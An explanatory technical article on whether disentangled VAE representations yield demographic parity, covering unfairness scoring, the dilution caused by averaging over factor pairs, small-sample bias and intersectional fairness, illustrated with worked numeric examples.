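# Demographic parity in disentangled representations when the target and the sensitive attribute are correlated

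## Factors, learned representations and demographic parity

In machine learning, a representation is a short list of numbers that a model computes from a large input, such as an image, so that later predictors can use the list instead of the raw pixels. A representation is disentangled when each number encodes one underlying property of the input. Researchers have promoted disentangled representations as easier to interpret and reuse. They have also promoted them as a route to fairer predictions, because if a protected attribute such as sex has its own number, a predictor of something else can ignore that number. Most methods for learning disentangled representations assume that the underlying properties vary independently, which they seldom do in data about people.

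*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with foot length and body height. Tall people tend to have long feet. If a predictor has to estimate foot length from photographs, and its estimates should not depend on height, then foot length is the target factor (y) and height is the sensitive factor (s), which stands in for a protected attribute. People can easily imagine long feet on a short body, but a model trained only on ordinary photographs gets little evidence that the two properties are separate, and may store them as a single number for overall size. Researchers had mostly tested disentangling methods on data without such correlations, as if there were as many small-footed tall people as small-footed short ones.

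### Factors of variation and why they correlate

Factors of variation are the underlying properties whose values together generate an observation, such as foot length, height, lighting and camera angle for an image. In the usual model, the values of all the factors, c = (c₁, …, cₙ), are drawn from a joint distribution p(c), and the observation x is then drawn from p(x | c). Which properties count as factors depends on the task. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) uses "factor" only for properties that are relevant to the outcome of interest and calls the others nuisances. If the task is to describe fruit in pictures, shape and colour are factors, while the fruit's shadow is a nuisance.

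Nobody knows every factor behind a real photograph, so research on disentanglement relies heavily on computer-generated images, where the programmer sets every factor. One standard dataset, dSprites, consists of white shapes on a black background. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, list 3 shapes, 6 sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis, for a total of 737,280 combinations. In the standard version every combination is equally likely, so the factors are independent. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025) still uses datasets with independent factors for its main experiments, but acknowledges that real cases are different.

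Factors are independent when their joint distribution is the product of their individual distributions, p(c₁, …, cₙ) = p(c₁) × … × p(cₙ). Träuble and colleagues call factors correlated whenever this equation fails. Their definition includes any statistical dependence, while the usual correlation coefficient measures only linear relationships.

Two factors can be correlated because one directly affects the other, as age affects height in children, or because both share a common cause (a confounder), as age and sex affect both foot length and height. If somebody intervenes on one factor alone, the other changes if the first is its cause, but not if the two only share a cause. Both kinds of correlation can produce the same table of frequencies, so a model given only the frequencies cannot distinguish them. Correlations also shift between populations. Träuble and colleagues imagine training photographs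 from a single sex and a narrow age bracket, and argue that a model that kept the two correlated factors separate would probably perform better on people of another sex or age.

### The variational autoencoder

Most of the models in this literature are variational autoencoders (VAEs), which Kingma and Welling (2013) introduced in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. A VAE consists of two neural networks that train together. The encoder takes an image x and returns, for each latent dimension j, a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. A latent dimension is one coordinate of the representation. The model then draws a value for each dimension by adding noise to the mean, zⱼ = μⱼ + σⱼε, with ε from a standard Gaussian distribution. The decoder takes the resulting vector z and reconstructs the image from it. Training maximises the following quantity, averaged over the dataset:

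E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures reconstruction, or how probable the original image is under the decoder, given codes z drawn from the encoder's distribution q(z | x). The second term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which penalises the encoder according to how far q(z | x) is from a fixed prior p(z). The prior is normally a Gaussian with independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and variance 1. For the usual Gaussian encoder, the penalty is ½ Σⱼ(μⱼ² + σⱼ² − log σⱼ² − 1).

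If a dimension has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image, its penalty is zero, but its value is pure noise and gives the decoder no information about the image. For the dimension to transmit information, its means have to spread out across images or its noise has to shrink, and either change increases the penalty. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (Burgess, Higgins and colleagues, 2018) therefore describes the latent dimensions as a set of noisy channels with limited capacity.

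The training uses no labels. Afterward, researchers usually take the vector of means, without the noise, as the representation and train a downstream classifier on it to predict a target factor. Nothing in the objective gives an individual dimension a meaning. For example, Burgess and colleagues trained a plain VAE on images of a single blurred spot that varied only in horizontal and vertical position. The model spread these two factors over four latent dimensions, and the reconstructed position had sudden jumps.

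### Six ways to press for separate dimensions

Several research groups have added a regulariser, an extra term or weight in the objective, to learn more disentangled representations. Six variants appear repeatedly in the large experiments.

The β-VAE, from Irina Higgins and colleagues, multiplies the divergence term by β, which is greater than 1. This tightens the capacity limit and pushes the code closer to the prior, whose dimensions are independent. With β at 150, the model used only two latent dimensions to encode the blurred spots.

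Burgess and colleagues proposed AnnealedVAE, which holds the divergence near a target value C and raises C during training, so that the factors that help reconstruction most enter the code first and later ones can take their own dimensions. To test this idea, they gave a simplified model the true factors of dSprites and increased its capacity. At 3.1 nats (a unit of information), the images showed only the shape's position. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the kind of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8.

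Chen and colleagues show that the divergence term, averaged over the dataset, splits into three parts: the information that the code contains about the image, the dependence among the latent dimensions, and the distance of each dimension from its prior. The second part is called total correlation, KL(q(z) ‖ Πⱼ q(zⱼ)), where q(z) is the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. A large β penalises all three parts, including the information that the decoder needs, so reconstructions get worse. To avoid this, FactorVAE, presented in *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018), adds a penalty on total correlation alone, estimated by a second network trained to distinguish real codes from codes with shuffled dimensions. The β-TCVAE of Chen and colleagues puts extra weight on the same quantity but estimates it from small batches of data, without a second network.

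*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) proposes two methods based on covariances. DIP-VAE-I pushes the covariance matrix of the encoder's means towards the identity matrix, so that different dimensions are uncorrelated. DIP-VAE-II does the same to the covariance matrix of the noisy codes.

All six reward independence, or at least a lack of linear correlation, among latent dimensions. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that low total correlation is necessary but not sufficient for disentanglement, since an encoder that ignores the image has a total correlation of zero. They also note that their notion of disentanglement does not allow for correlated factors.

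Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The choice among the six methods explained on average only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The rest was due to the random seed, which sets the arbitrary starting point of a training run.

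### What "disentangled" means exactly

Informally, a representation is disentangled if changing one factor changes exactly one latent dimension. Träuble and colleagues make this precise with a smooth, invertible map f from the factors c to the latent dimensions z. The Jacobian of f is the table of its partial derivatives. The entry in row i and column j, ∂zᵢ/∂cⱼ, is the rate at which latent dimension i changes with factor j when the other factors stay fixed. The representation is disentangled if this table is diagonal up to a reordering, meaning each row and each column has exactly one nonzero entry, and entangled otherwise.

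Let c₁ be foot length and c₂ height, both in standardised units. The code z₁ = 2c₂, z₂ = −c₁ is disentangled, because order, sign and scale do not matter. The code

z₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2,  z₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2

is entangled. Its first dimension is something like overall size and its second is the length of the feet relative to height, so a change in either factor moves both. (For a factor such as colour, which comes in categories, derivatives do not exist, and one has to fall back on the informal version.)

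A representation can have uncorrelated latent dimensions and still lack this property. Suppose the two factors are independent standard Gaussians. The entangled code above is a rotation of them, so its dimensions are also independent standard Gaussians, even though each one mixes both factors. Locatello and colleagues prove more generally that, for any set of two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many transformations mix every factor into every dimension while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The proof converts the factors to Gaussians, rotates them and converts them back. No method that uses only unlabelled images can distinguish the mixed version from the separated one, so success depends on assumptions built into the model and on luck with the data.

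If foot length and height have a correlation of 0.8, the dimensions of the disentangled code z₁ = c₁, z₂ = c₂ have the same correlation. The entangled code's dimensions have variances of 1.8 and 0.2 and are uncorrelated. A penalty on correlated dimensions would therefore wrongly favour the entangled code.

The regularisers achieve only partial decorrelation. Locatello and colleagues found that stronger regularisation generally lowered the total correlation of the noisy codes but raised that of the means, which the downstream classifier receives. DIP-VAE-I, which acts on the means directly, was the exception.

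Researchers have not settled on one definition of disentanglement. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) defines it through statistical independence, requiring the density that the decoder produces to split into independent one-dimensional pieces. Correlated factors such as foot length and height could not be those pieces. Almudévar and Ortega allow for dependence between factors, so the dimension for foot length may be informative about height, provided that it adds nothing about height once the foot length is known. The Jacobian definition also suits correlated factors, because it concerns how the code responds to changes in the factors, regardless of how often each combination of factors occurs in the data.

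### Demographic parity and two other standards

Fairness in this literature usually means demographic parity. Locatello, Abbati and colleagues (2019), in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations*, state it for a prediction ŷ of the target factor as

p(ŷ = y | s = s₁) = p(ŷ = y | s = s₂) for all y, s₁ and s₂.

Demographic parity means that the predictions have the same distribution whatever the value of the sensitive factor. For example, if height is the sensitive factor and a classifier sorts people into long-footed and short-footed, it must label the same share of tall people and short people as long-footed. The formula does not include the true foot lengths. In this fairness study, the sensitive factor is not observed while the encoder or the classifier is training, and is used only afterwards to check the predictions.

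Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds takes the true value of y into account. It requires that, among people with the same true y, predictions have the same distribution in every group. For a yes-or-no prediction, this means equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates across groups. Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, compares individuals rather than group statistics. It requires that people who are similar under some agreed measure receive similar predictions.

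A hypothetical hiring example shows how the three differ. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, with 60 qualified in A and 40 in B. Two applicants are "similar" if they are equally qualified.

| Selection rule | Selected, A / B | Qualified but rejected, A / B | Unqualified but selected, A / B | Demographic parity | Equalized odds | Individual fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All qualified applicants and nobody else | 60 / 40 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | No | Yes | Yes |
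| 50 from each group, qualified applicants first | 50 / 50 | 17% / 0% | 0% / 17% | Yes | No | No |
| Odd file numbers, half of every category | 50 / 50 | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | Yes | Yes | No |

The flawless rule fails demographic parity because the groups have different base rates (shares of qualified people). Removing the disparity means rejecting ten qualified applicants from A and accepting ten unqualified ones from B. The file-number rule passes both group tests, although it is useless for hiring. Demographic parity constrains how many people a rule selects from each group, but not which ones. *Measuring Group Fairness*, a tutorial for the software library Fairlearn, also points out this weakness.

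The tutorial gives two possible reasons for insisting on demographic parity. One may believe the groups are actually equal and the recorded difference comes from biased measurement, for example from past hiring decisions. Or one may accept that the difference is real but think it should not exist, because it comes from circumstances outside people's control. Someone who accepts neither has little reason to call the first row of the table unfair.

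The tutorial uses data from one Florida county on COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. With scores of 5 or more out of 10 counted as predictions of reoffending, the tool flagged 58% of Black and 33% of white defendants, violating demographic parity by 25 percentage points. It also violated equalized odds, with a false positive rate of 42% for Black and 22% for white defendants, and a false negative rate of 28% for Black and 50% for white defendants. The recorded rates of reoffending within two years were 52% for Black and 39% for white defendants. A predictor that got every case right would reproduce those base rates, and so would still violate demographic parity by 13 points. The data alone cannot show whether the 13 points reflect behaviour or policing, because the records count arrests and miss any offence that did not lead to one.

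## Scoring one pair of factors, and what an average over pairs hides

Demographic parity either holds or fails, and hardly any trained classifier satisfies it exactly. To compare thousands of representations, researchers therefore need to measure the size of the violation. In their fairness study, Locatello and colleagues scored one target factor and one sensitive factor at a time, then averaged the scores over all possible pairs. Träuble and colleagues were studying two factors they had deliberately correlated, so they reported the score for that pair alone. A representation can have a low average violation and still be very unfair for the pair somebody cares about.

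### The score for one pair

The pairwise unfairness score is

unfairness(ŷ) = (1/|S|) Σₛ TV(p(ŷ), p(ŷ | s))

Here |S| is the number of values that the sensitive factor can take, p(ŷ) is the distribution of predictions over all test examples, and p(ŷ | s) is their distribution among examples with one particular value of s. TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

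TV(p, q) = ½ Σᵧ |p(y) − q(y)|

The total variation distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. It equals the smallest share of predictions that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a classifier for the shapes in dSprites answers "ellipse" for 40% of all images and "square" and "heart" for 30% each. For the smallest shapes, which are harder to tell apart, the shares are 50%, 25% and 25%. The distance is ½(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.10, so one in ten predictions for the smallest shapes would have to change to match the shares for all images.

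To compute the score, Locatello and colleagues train a classifier to predict y from a finished representation, using 10,000 labelled examples. They use gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. It was more accurate than logistic regression. They then use the image generator to set s to each of its values in turn while the other factors vary, and record the distribution of the classifier's predictions for each value. If the factors are independent, setting s gives the same distributions as observing it. The score is the mean distance between these distributions and the overall distribution of predictions.

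Training does not use s, so one classifier per target can serve for every sensitive factor. With six factors, six classifiers cover all 30 pairs of a target and a different sensitive factor.

For a yes-or-no prediction, the total variation distance is the difference between two rates of positive predictions. Suppose a classifier gives positive predictions to 70%, 50% and 30% of three equally large groups. The overall rate is 50%, so the groups' distances from it are 0.2, 0 and 0.2, and the score is their mean, 0.133. The maximum distance is 0.2, and the difference between the highest and lowest groups is 0.4. All three numbers describe the same classifier, so a figure for "unfairness" means little unless the reader knows which measure it uses.

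The formula compares each group with the whole population, while the definition of demographic parity compares groups with each other. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics* cites a proof by Alekh Agarwal and colleagues that, for yes-or-no predictions, parity holds exactly when every group's rate equals the overall rate. A score of zero therefore means parity under either comparison. However, scores above zero are smaller than the gaps between groups. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, the pairwise unfairness score is half the gap, whatever the sizes of the groups. The 25-point gap between Black and white defendants in the COMPAS data would give a score of 0.125. Monnier, George and colleagues, in *MIFair*, note that practitioners often regard gaps of up to 0.2 as acceptable, which would be a score of 0.1.

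Differences between rates also look small when positive predictions are rare. If a classifier selects 2% of one group and 1% of another, the score is only 0.005, although members of the first group are twice as likely to be selected. A ratio would show this. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023), a survey of fairness measures in language processing, describes the "80% rule", which requires a ratio of at least 0.8. This classifier would fail with a ratio of 0.5.

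The highest possible score depends on the factors. If all values of s are equally common, the score cannot exceed 1 − 1/m, where m is the number of values of s or of y, whichever is smaller. The limit is at most 0.5 for a yes-or-no classifier. In dSprites, it is 0.67 for predicting one of three shapes and 0.97 for predicting one of 32 horizontal positions with rotation as the sensitive factor. A score of 0.4 is therefore close to the worst case for a yes-or-no classifier but far from it for horizontal position.

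Even within one pair, the mean over values of s can hide a large disparity at one of them. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gives positive predictions to half of the images at 39 of the 40 rotations in dSprites, and to every image at the remaining one. The distance for that rotation is 0.49, but the score for the pair is only 0.024.

### Averaging over pairs

Locatello and colleagues report one number per representation, the mean of the pairwise scores over all targets and sensitive factors. The order within a pair matters, because predicting size without depending on shape is a different task from predicting shape without depending on size. With n factors, there are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, or 20 for the five factors of dSprites.

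Some invented numbers show how this average dilutes a problem. Suppose there are six factors, and therefore 30 ordered pairs. Two of the factors, foot length and height, are strongly correlated in the training data, and the representation mixes them. The score is 0.45 whichever of them is the target, and 0.05 for each of the other 28 pairs. The average is

(28 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.45) / 30 = 0.077

If the correlated pair had scored 0.05 like all the others, the average would have been 0.05. A ninefold increase for the pair that matters raises the average by less than 0.03, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between training runs.

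The dilution gets worse as the number of factors grows. With the same scores of 0.45 and 0.05, the average would be 0.183 for three factors and 0.059 for ten. Adding harmless factors to the evaluation, such as the colour of the floor, could make a representation look fairer without changing it or the predictions of foot length.

An average can also rank representations in the wrong order for a particular use. The next table compares three invented representations, each with six factors. A is the one just described, and B scores 0.08 on every pair. C is like A, except that its two high scores are for background colour and camera angle. The quadratic mean is the square root of the mean of the squared scores, which gives large scores more weight.

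| Representation | Mean | Quadratic mean | Maximum | Foot length and height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: mixes foot length and height | 0.077 | 0.126 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| B: slightly unfair for every pair | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| C: mixes background colour and camera angle | 0.077 | 0.126 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

A and C are equally good by the mean and B is slightly worse, but B is much better than both by the maximum. Someone who wants to estimate foot length without depending on height should choose C and avoid A, but only the last column distinguishes A from C.

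Träuble and colleagues suspect that averaging causes a similar problem for overall measures of disentanglement, which did not clearly respond to the correlations in their data.

### What the 2021 study measured

In an appendix on implementation, Träuble and colleagues explain that they report "the individual demographic parities" for the correlated factors instead of the overall average of total variation from the 2019 fairness study. "Individual" here means that each score is for one pair of factors, not that it measures individual fairness. The score compares groups, so a classifier that treats two identical people differently could still get a perfect score.

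The appendix and the main text also describe the unfairness score differently. The main text describes it as a variant of demographic parity that computes the mutual information between latent dimensions and factors, and cites the 2019 fairness study for it. Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero only if the two are independent.

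The two descriptions cannot both be right. Mutual information between latent dimensions and factors involves no predictions, so it cannot measure a violation of demographic parity. It also does not match the cited study, in which Locatello and colleagues use mutual information to define some disentanglement scores but total variation to define unfairness. The description in the appendix is therefore more plausible. The documentation of Google Research's *disentanglement_lib* (2019), the software library both studies build on, does not resolve the discrepancy, because it names the file that computes the fairness scores but does not give the formula.

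Mutual information could serve as a measure of demographic parity if one computed it between the sensitive factor and the predictions, as Monnier and colleagues do. It would then be

I(s; ŷ) = Σₛ p(s) KL(p(ŷ | s) ‖ p(ŷ))

When all values of s are equally common, the mutual information is the same kind of mean as the pairwise unfairness score, with the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of total variation. Both measures are zero for the same classifiers, but their other values differ. For the three groups with positive rates of 70%, 50% and 30%, the mutual information is 0.055 nats, while the total variation score is 0.133. The discrepancy in the 2021 study therefore affects how to read the size of its unfairness scores and whether one can compare them with those of 2019.

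### Choosing between the average, the pair and the maximum

There is a good case for the average when the people who train a representation do not know which prediction tasks it will be used for. Locatello and colleagues mention general-purpose representations of large image collections, and models of the world that a robot learns from video. Privacy may also prevent anyone from recording the sensitive attribute. Without a particular pair to test, people can still use the average to compare which representation tends to be fairest. It is the expected unfairness if somebody picks a target and a sensitive factor at random, with every pair equally likely.

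Some pairs are more likely to come up in practice than others. Few people will ever need predictions of camera angle that do not depend on floor colour. The factors people worry about are often correlated with the target, which is usually why they worry. An unweighted average therefore gives too little weight to the pairs that are most likely to matter. Han and colleagues point out that the average can be weighted, so likely or harmful combinations could count for more. But somebody would have to choose the weights, and putting most of the weight on one pair would give a result close to a pairwise score.

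If the risk is known in advance, the score for that pair is more useful than the average over all pairs. A lender who knows that repayment is the target and sex is a protected attribute gains nothing from learning that the representation is fair for 28 other combinations. But somebody has to name the pair to check, and they won't name two factors that they don't suspect are correlated.

A single pair's score is also noisier than an average over pairs. If the errors of 30 pairwise scores were independent, the typical error of their average would be 18% of the typical error of one score. The actual reduction is smaller because all the pairs share a representation and many share a classifier. Träuble and colleagues reduce the noise differently, by training 180 models for each combination of dataset and correlation strength.

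Pairwise scores also make cherry-picking possible. Suppose the true score is 0.05 for all 30 pairs, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.02. The lowest measured score will be about 0.01 on average, and the highest about 0.09. A developer could report only the lowest score, or a critic only the highest, even though the true scores are identical. Choosing the pair before measuring prevents this. In the 2021 study, Träuble and colleagues introduced the correlation between two particular factors, so the experimental design determines which pair to score.

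The maximum over all pairs is one possible compromise. Nobody has to name a pair, and 28 good scores cannot hide two bad ones. Han and colleagues treat it as one end of a family of averages,

M = ((1/n) Σᵢ vᵢʳ)^(1/r)

where v₁, …, vₙ are the scores. The exponent r determines how much the largest scores count. With r = 1, this is the ordinary mean, with r = 2 the quadratic mean, and as r grows without limit it approaches the maximum. They recommend an extreme value when the worst case is the main concern, and a mean when all cases deserve equal weight. Their discussion concerns groups of people and classes of predictions, but the same reasoning applies to pairs of factors.

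The maximum tends to come from a pair whose measurement error happened to be large, as in the example with 30 equal pairs. It can also lead to rejecting a representation because of a pair that has no social meaning, like C in the table.

When there are only a few factors, researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by publishing the whole matrix of scores, with a row for each target and a column for each sensitive factor. Readers can then look up a particular pair or compute whichever average they think is appropriate. For six factors, the matrix has 30 scores. Printing a matrix for each of 12,600 models is impractical, but researchers can publish the matrices as data and summarize them in the text. Han and colleagues also ask researchers to report the joint distribution of the target and the protected attribute, the number of examples in each group, and the reasons for each choice of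 average. The joint distribution is especially useful because it shows which factors are correlated.

### Small groups make disparities look larger

Small groups also make disparities look larger than they are in the pairwise score, the average and the maximum. Even if a classifier gives positive predictions to half of every group in the long run, the rates in a finite sample will still differ a little by chance. The score uses absolute differences, so chance deviations above and below the long-run rate both increase it instead of cancelling out.

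The effect can be large even for a perfectly fair classifier, whose true score is zero. Suppose somebody tests such a classifier on 1,000 examples, and it answers yes half of the time and no the other half. If the sensitive factor has two equally common values, the expected score is about 0.013. If it has 40 values, with 25 examples each, the expected score is about 0.079. If the classifier also has ten equally common answers instead of two, the expected score is about 0.24.

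Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, studied this problem for several common measures of the differences between groups. They prove that one of these, the mean absolute deviation from the average group, is biased upwards. It is identical to the pairwise unfairness score when predictions are yes-or-no and the groups are equally large. In simulations, they divided 5,000 people into between 5 and 150 equal groups. All the measures they tested were biased upwards, including the gap between the highest and lowest group, and the bias increased with the number of groups. An auditor could therefore conclude that a model is less fair across languages than across age brackets just because there are more languages.

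Averaging over pairs reduces random error, but it does not remove this bias, because the bias has the same direction for every pair.

Lum and colleagues can calculate the bias exactly for one measure, the variance between groups. On average, the measured variance equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance of the groups' rates. In one of their scenarios, 100 groups of 50 people all have a true accuracy of 80%. The sampling variance of each group's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032, so the measured accuracies have a standard deviation of almost six percentage points. Subtracting an estimate of the sampling variance removes the bias.

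Uncertainty intervals need a second correction. They are often computed with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data with replacement and recomputes the measure each time. The original sample already contains chance differences between groups, and resampling adds more. In 1,000 simulations of the scenario with 100 equal groups and no true disparity, the 95% intervals never contained the true value without correction or with only the first correction. With both corrections, 99.7% of them did. When the groups differed, the intervals contained the true value 15.4% of the time without correction, 67.6% with one correction and 94.9% with both.

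Lum and colleagues also tried the method on the Adult dataset, which contains 48,842 records from the 1994 US census. They trained a classifier to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year and compared groups by race and by age. The oldest of the eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test data, or about 15 people. For the true positive rate, the share of high earners the classifier identifies, the uncorrected intervals indicated definite disparities by race and by age, but the corrected intervals included zero. The corrected results are therefore consistent with equal rates across groups, but do not prove them equal. The true positive rate matters for equalized odds, whereas demographic parity depends on the rate of positive predictions. One can estimate that rate from everyone in a group, not only the high earners, so the bias is usually smaller.

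The corrections apply to the variance, not to total variation. An auditor can estimate the effect of chance on the pairwise unfairness score by repeatedly shuffling the sensitive labels among the test examples and recomputing the score. If the real score is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, there is little evidence of unfairness. Leaving out small groups would also reduce the bias, but Lum and colleagues warn that this could further marginalise people who are already marginalised.

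Researchers who work with rendered images can mostly avoid the problem. They can produce as many test images as they like for every value of s and reuse the same settings of all the other factors, which is impossible with census records. A classifier that does not respond to s then makes the same predictions for every value of s and scores exactly zero.

### Combinations of sensitive attributes

Even a complete and exact matrix of pairwise scores can miss serious unfairness, because each score covers only one sensitive factor. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel et al., 2017) gives a simple example. Race and gender are independent in a population that is half Black and half white, and half men and half women. A classifier gives a positive prediction only to Black men and white women.

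| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The pairwise unfairness score is zero for both race and gender. If the four combinations of race and gender count as four values of one sensitive factor, each combination's rate is 0.5 away from the overall rate, so the score is 0.5, the maximum for a yes-or-no classifier.

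Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. It can arise without bad intentions, and they found similar violations after applying standard learning methods to real data. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a 2026 review, describes experiments from 2019 in which several common methods for making classifiers fairer often achieved parity for each attribute separately but left substantial disparities between combinations of attributes.

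Checking every combination of attributes is hard because the number of combinations grows quickly. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes have 262,144 of them. Requiring parity for every conceivable group of people is also unworkable, because any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it misclassifies. Kearns and colleagues therefore require parity only across groups defined by a limited set of rules about the protected attributes, such as "Black and female". They multiply each group's share of the population by the difference between its rate of positive predictions and the overall rate, and require the product to stay below a threshold.

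In the example, Black women are a quarter of the population and their rate is 0.5 below the overall rate, so the product is 0.125. But if a group makes up 1% of a population and never receives a positive prediction, while the overall rate is 50%, the product is 0.005, which would pass a threshold of 0.01. Kearns and colleagues accept this because nobody can reliably estimate the rates of very small groups. The pairwise unfairness score instead gives each value of s the same weight, however few people have it. This keeps small groups from being ignored, but their less reliable estimates count as much as those for larger groups.

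With enough data, an auditor can estimate the rates for many groups at once, but finding the worst group among so many is harder. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to the known learning problem of predicting the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes somewhat better than chance. If a rule such as "Black and female" helps predict who gets a positive decision, it also identifies a group that the classifier treats differently. Under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient algorithm can solve this problem in every case. However, ordinary learning methods often work well on real datasets, so an auditor can use them to search for such groups.

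When there are only a few attributes, one can treat each combination of their values as a value of s. Monnier and colleagues do this with race, sex and relationship status in the Adult dataset, reducing each to two values, which makes eight groups. However, combining attributes makes the groups smaller and the upward bias larger. In the Adult data, some combinations of race and gender have fewer than 50 people, and many combinations of race and ten-year age bracket have only one.

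Locatello et al. and Träuble et al. score sensitive factors only one at a time. Scoring combinations would be easy with rendered images, because one could treat each combination of, say, object colour and object size as a value of s and render as many images of it as needed.

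## The case for disentangling when the two factors are independent

If the target and the sensitive factor are independent, every group has the same base rate. A perfectly accurate classifier would then satisfy demographic parity, so accuracy and fairness would not conflict. Locatello and colleagues chose this case, the easiest for fair prediction, for their 2019 fairness study. They found that predictions can still be unfair, and argued that disentangled representations may help.

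### How an optimal predictor can treat equal groups differently

They prove in Theorem 1 that a predictor can match the true probabilities of the target given the observation and still violate demographic parity. The proof is a counterexample in which the factors y and s are each 0 or 1 and the observation is x = min(y, s), so x is 1 only if both factors are 1.

Consider a hypothetical job test. Let y be 1 if an applicant can do the job, and let s be 1 if the applicant speaks the language of the test. Applicants pass (x = 1) only if both are true. If y and s are independent and each is 1 for half the applicants, the four combinations of y and s are equally common.

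| Can do the job (y) | Speaks the language (s) | Passes the test (x) | Probability of a positive prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |

Everyone who passes can do the job, so p(y = 1 | x = 1) = 1. One of the three kinds of applicant who fail can do the job, so p(y = 1 | x = 0) = 1/3. The predictor predicts at random with these probabilities. Applicants who don't speak the language always fail, so they get a positive prediction with probability 1/3. Half of the speakers pass and half fail, so their probability is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. The gap is 33 percentage points, although half of each group can do the job. The pairwise unfairness score is 1/6.

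The result does not depend on the factors being evenly split. If a share b of the applicants can do the job and a share q speak the language, the gap is b(1 − b)/(1 − bq), which is above zero unless everyone or nobody can do the job, and which grows with q. If half of the applicants can do the job and 90% speak the language, the predictor gives a positive answer to 55% of the speakers and only 9% of the others. Few people then fail because of the language, so a failed test is stronger evidence that somebody can't do the job, and the predictor treats non-speakers' failures the same way.

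Locatello and colleagues call such a predictor perfect because p(ŷ | x) = p(y | x), but with fair coins it is right in only two thirds of cases. A predictor that always gave the more probable answer would be right in three quarters, but it would reject everyone who failed, which would widen the gap to 50 points.

The unfairness arises because y and s, though independent among all applicants, are dependent among those with the same test result. Of the applicants who fail, none of the speakers can do the job, but half of the non-speakers can. The test result alone does not distinguish failing speakers from failing non-speakers. If x also included the applicant's language, the predictor would give positive answers to half of the non-speakers and half of the speakers. Demographic parity would then hold, but the predictions for non-speakers would be random guesses.

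No representation can fix this example, because the observation lacks the necessary information. All non-speakers have x = 0, whatever their ability, so their rate of positive predictions is the rate for people who fail. The speakers' rate is an average of the rates for passing and failing. The two are equal only if the predictor ignores the test result. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that disentanglement may not help in such cases. The theorem proves that unfairness is possible when the factors are independent, but it gives no reason to expect disentangling to reduce it.

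### From separate dimensions to equal predictions

That reason comes from a separate argument about representations that do keep the two factors apart. It has four steps:

1. The target factor y and the sensitive factor s are independent.
2. The representation has a part r_y that depends only on y, and a part r_s that depends only on s.
3. For a classifier that already has r_y, the part r_s contains no further information about y, so p(y | r_y, r_s) = p(y | r_y).
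4. The best classifier can therefore ignore r_s. Since r_y is independent of s, predictions from r_y alone are too, and demographic parity holds.

Locatello and colleagues justify the third step by the independence of y and r_s, which is not enough in general. For example, if y records whether two tossed coins match, each coin alone is independent of y, but together they determine it. The first two steps rule this out. Since r_y varies only with y and r_s only with s, y and r_y are jointly independent of r_s.

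The argument does not require r_y to be accurate. Suppose r_y is a copy of y in which a random 20% of the values are wrong, regardless of s. A classifier that relies on r_y makes many errors, but equally often in both groups, so the unfairness score is zero. If the errors are more common for one value of s, then r_y depends on s and the argument fails. For example, a model might seem to store shape and size in separate dimensions but encode shape less reliably when the object is small. Predictions of shape could then depend on size.

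A trained classifier is also rarely the best possible one. It learns from a limited number of examples, in which r_s may be related to y by chance, and its training rewards accuracy but not ignoring s. Locatello and colleagues add that a classifier may fail to undo a complicated mixture of the two factors. This can cause unfairness even if the representation contains everything needed to predict y.

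For example, let y and s be fair coins again, and let an entangled code be z₁ = y + s and z₂ = y − s. Half the sum of z₁ and z₂ is y, so no information is missing. Now suppose a classifier can compare only one latent dimension with a threshold. One of its best options is to predict positive whenever z₁ is at least 1. It is then right in 75% of cases, but it gives positive predictions to half of the group with s = 0 and to everyone with s = 1. If it can also compare z₂ with a threshold, it can recover y exactly, and the disparity disappears. With the disentangled code z₁ = y and z₂ = s, one comparison recovers y exactly.

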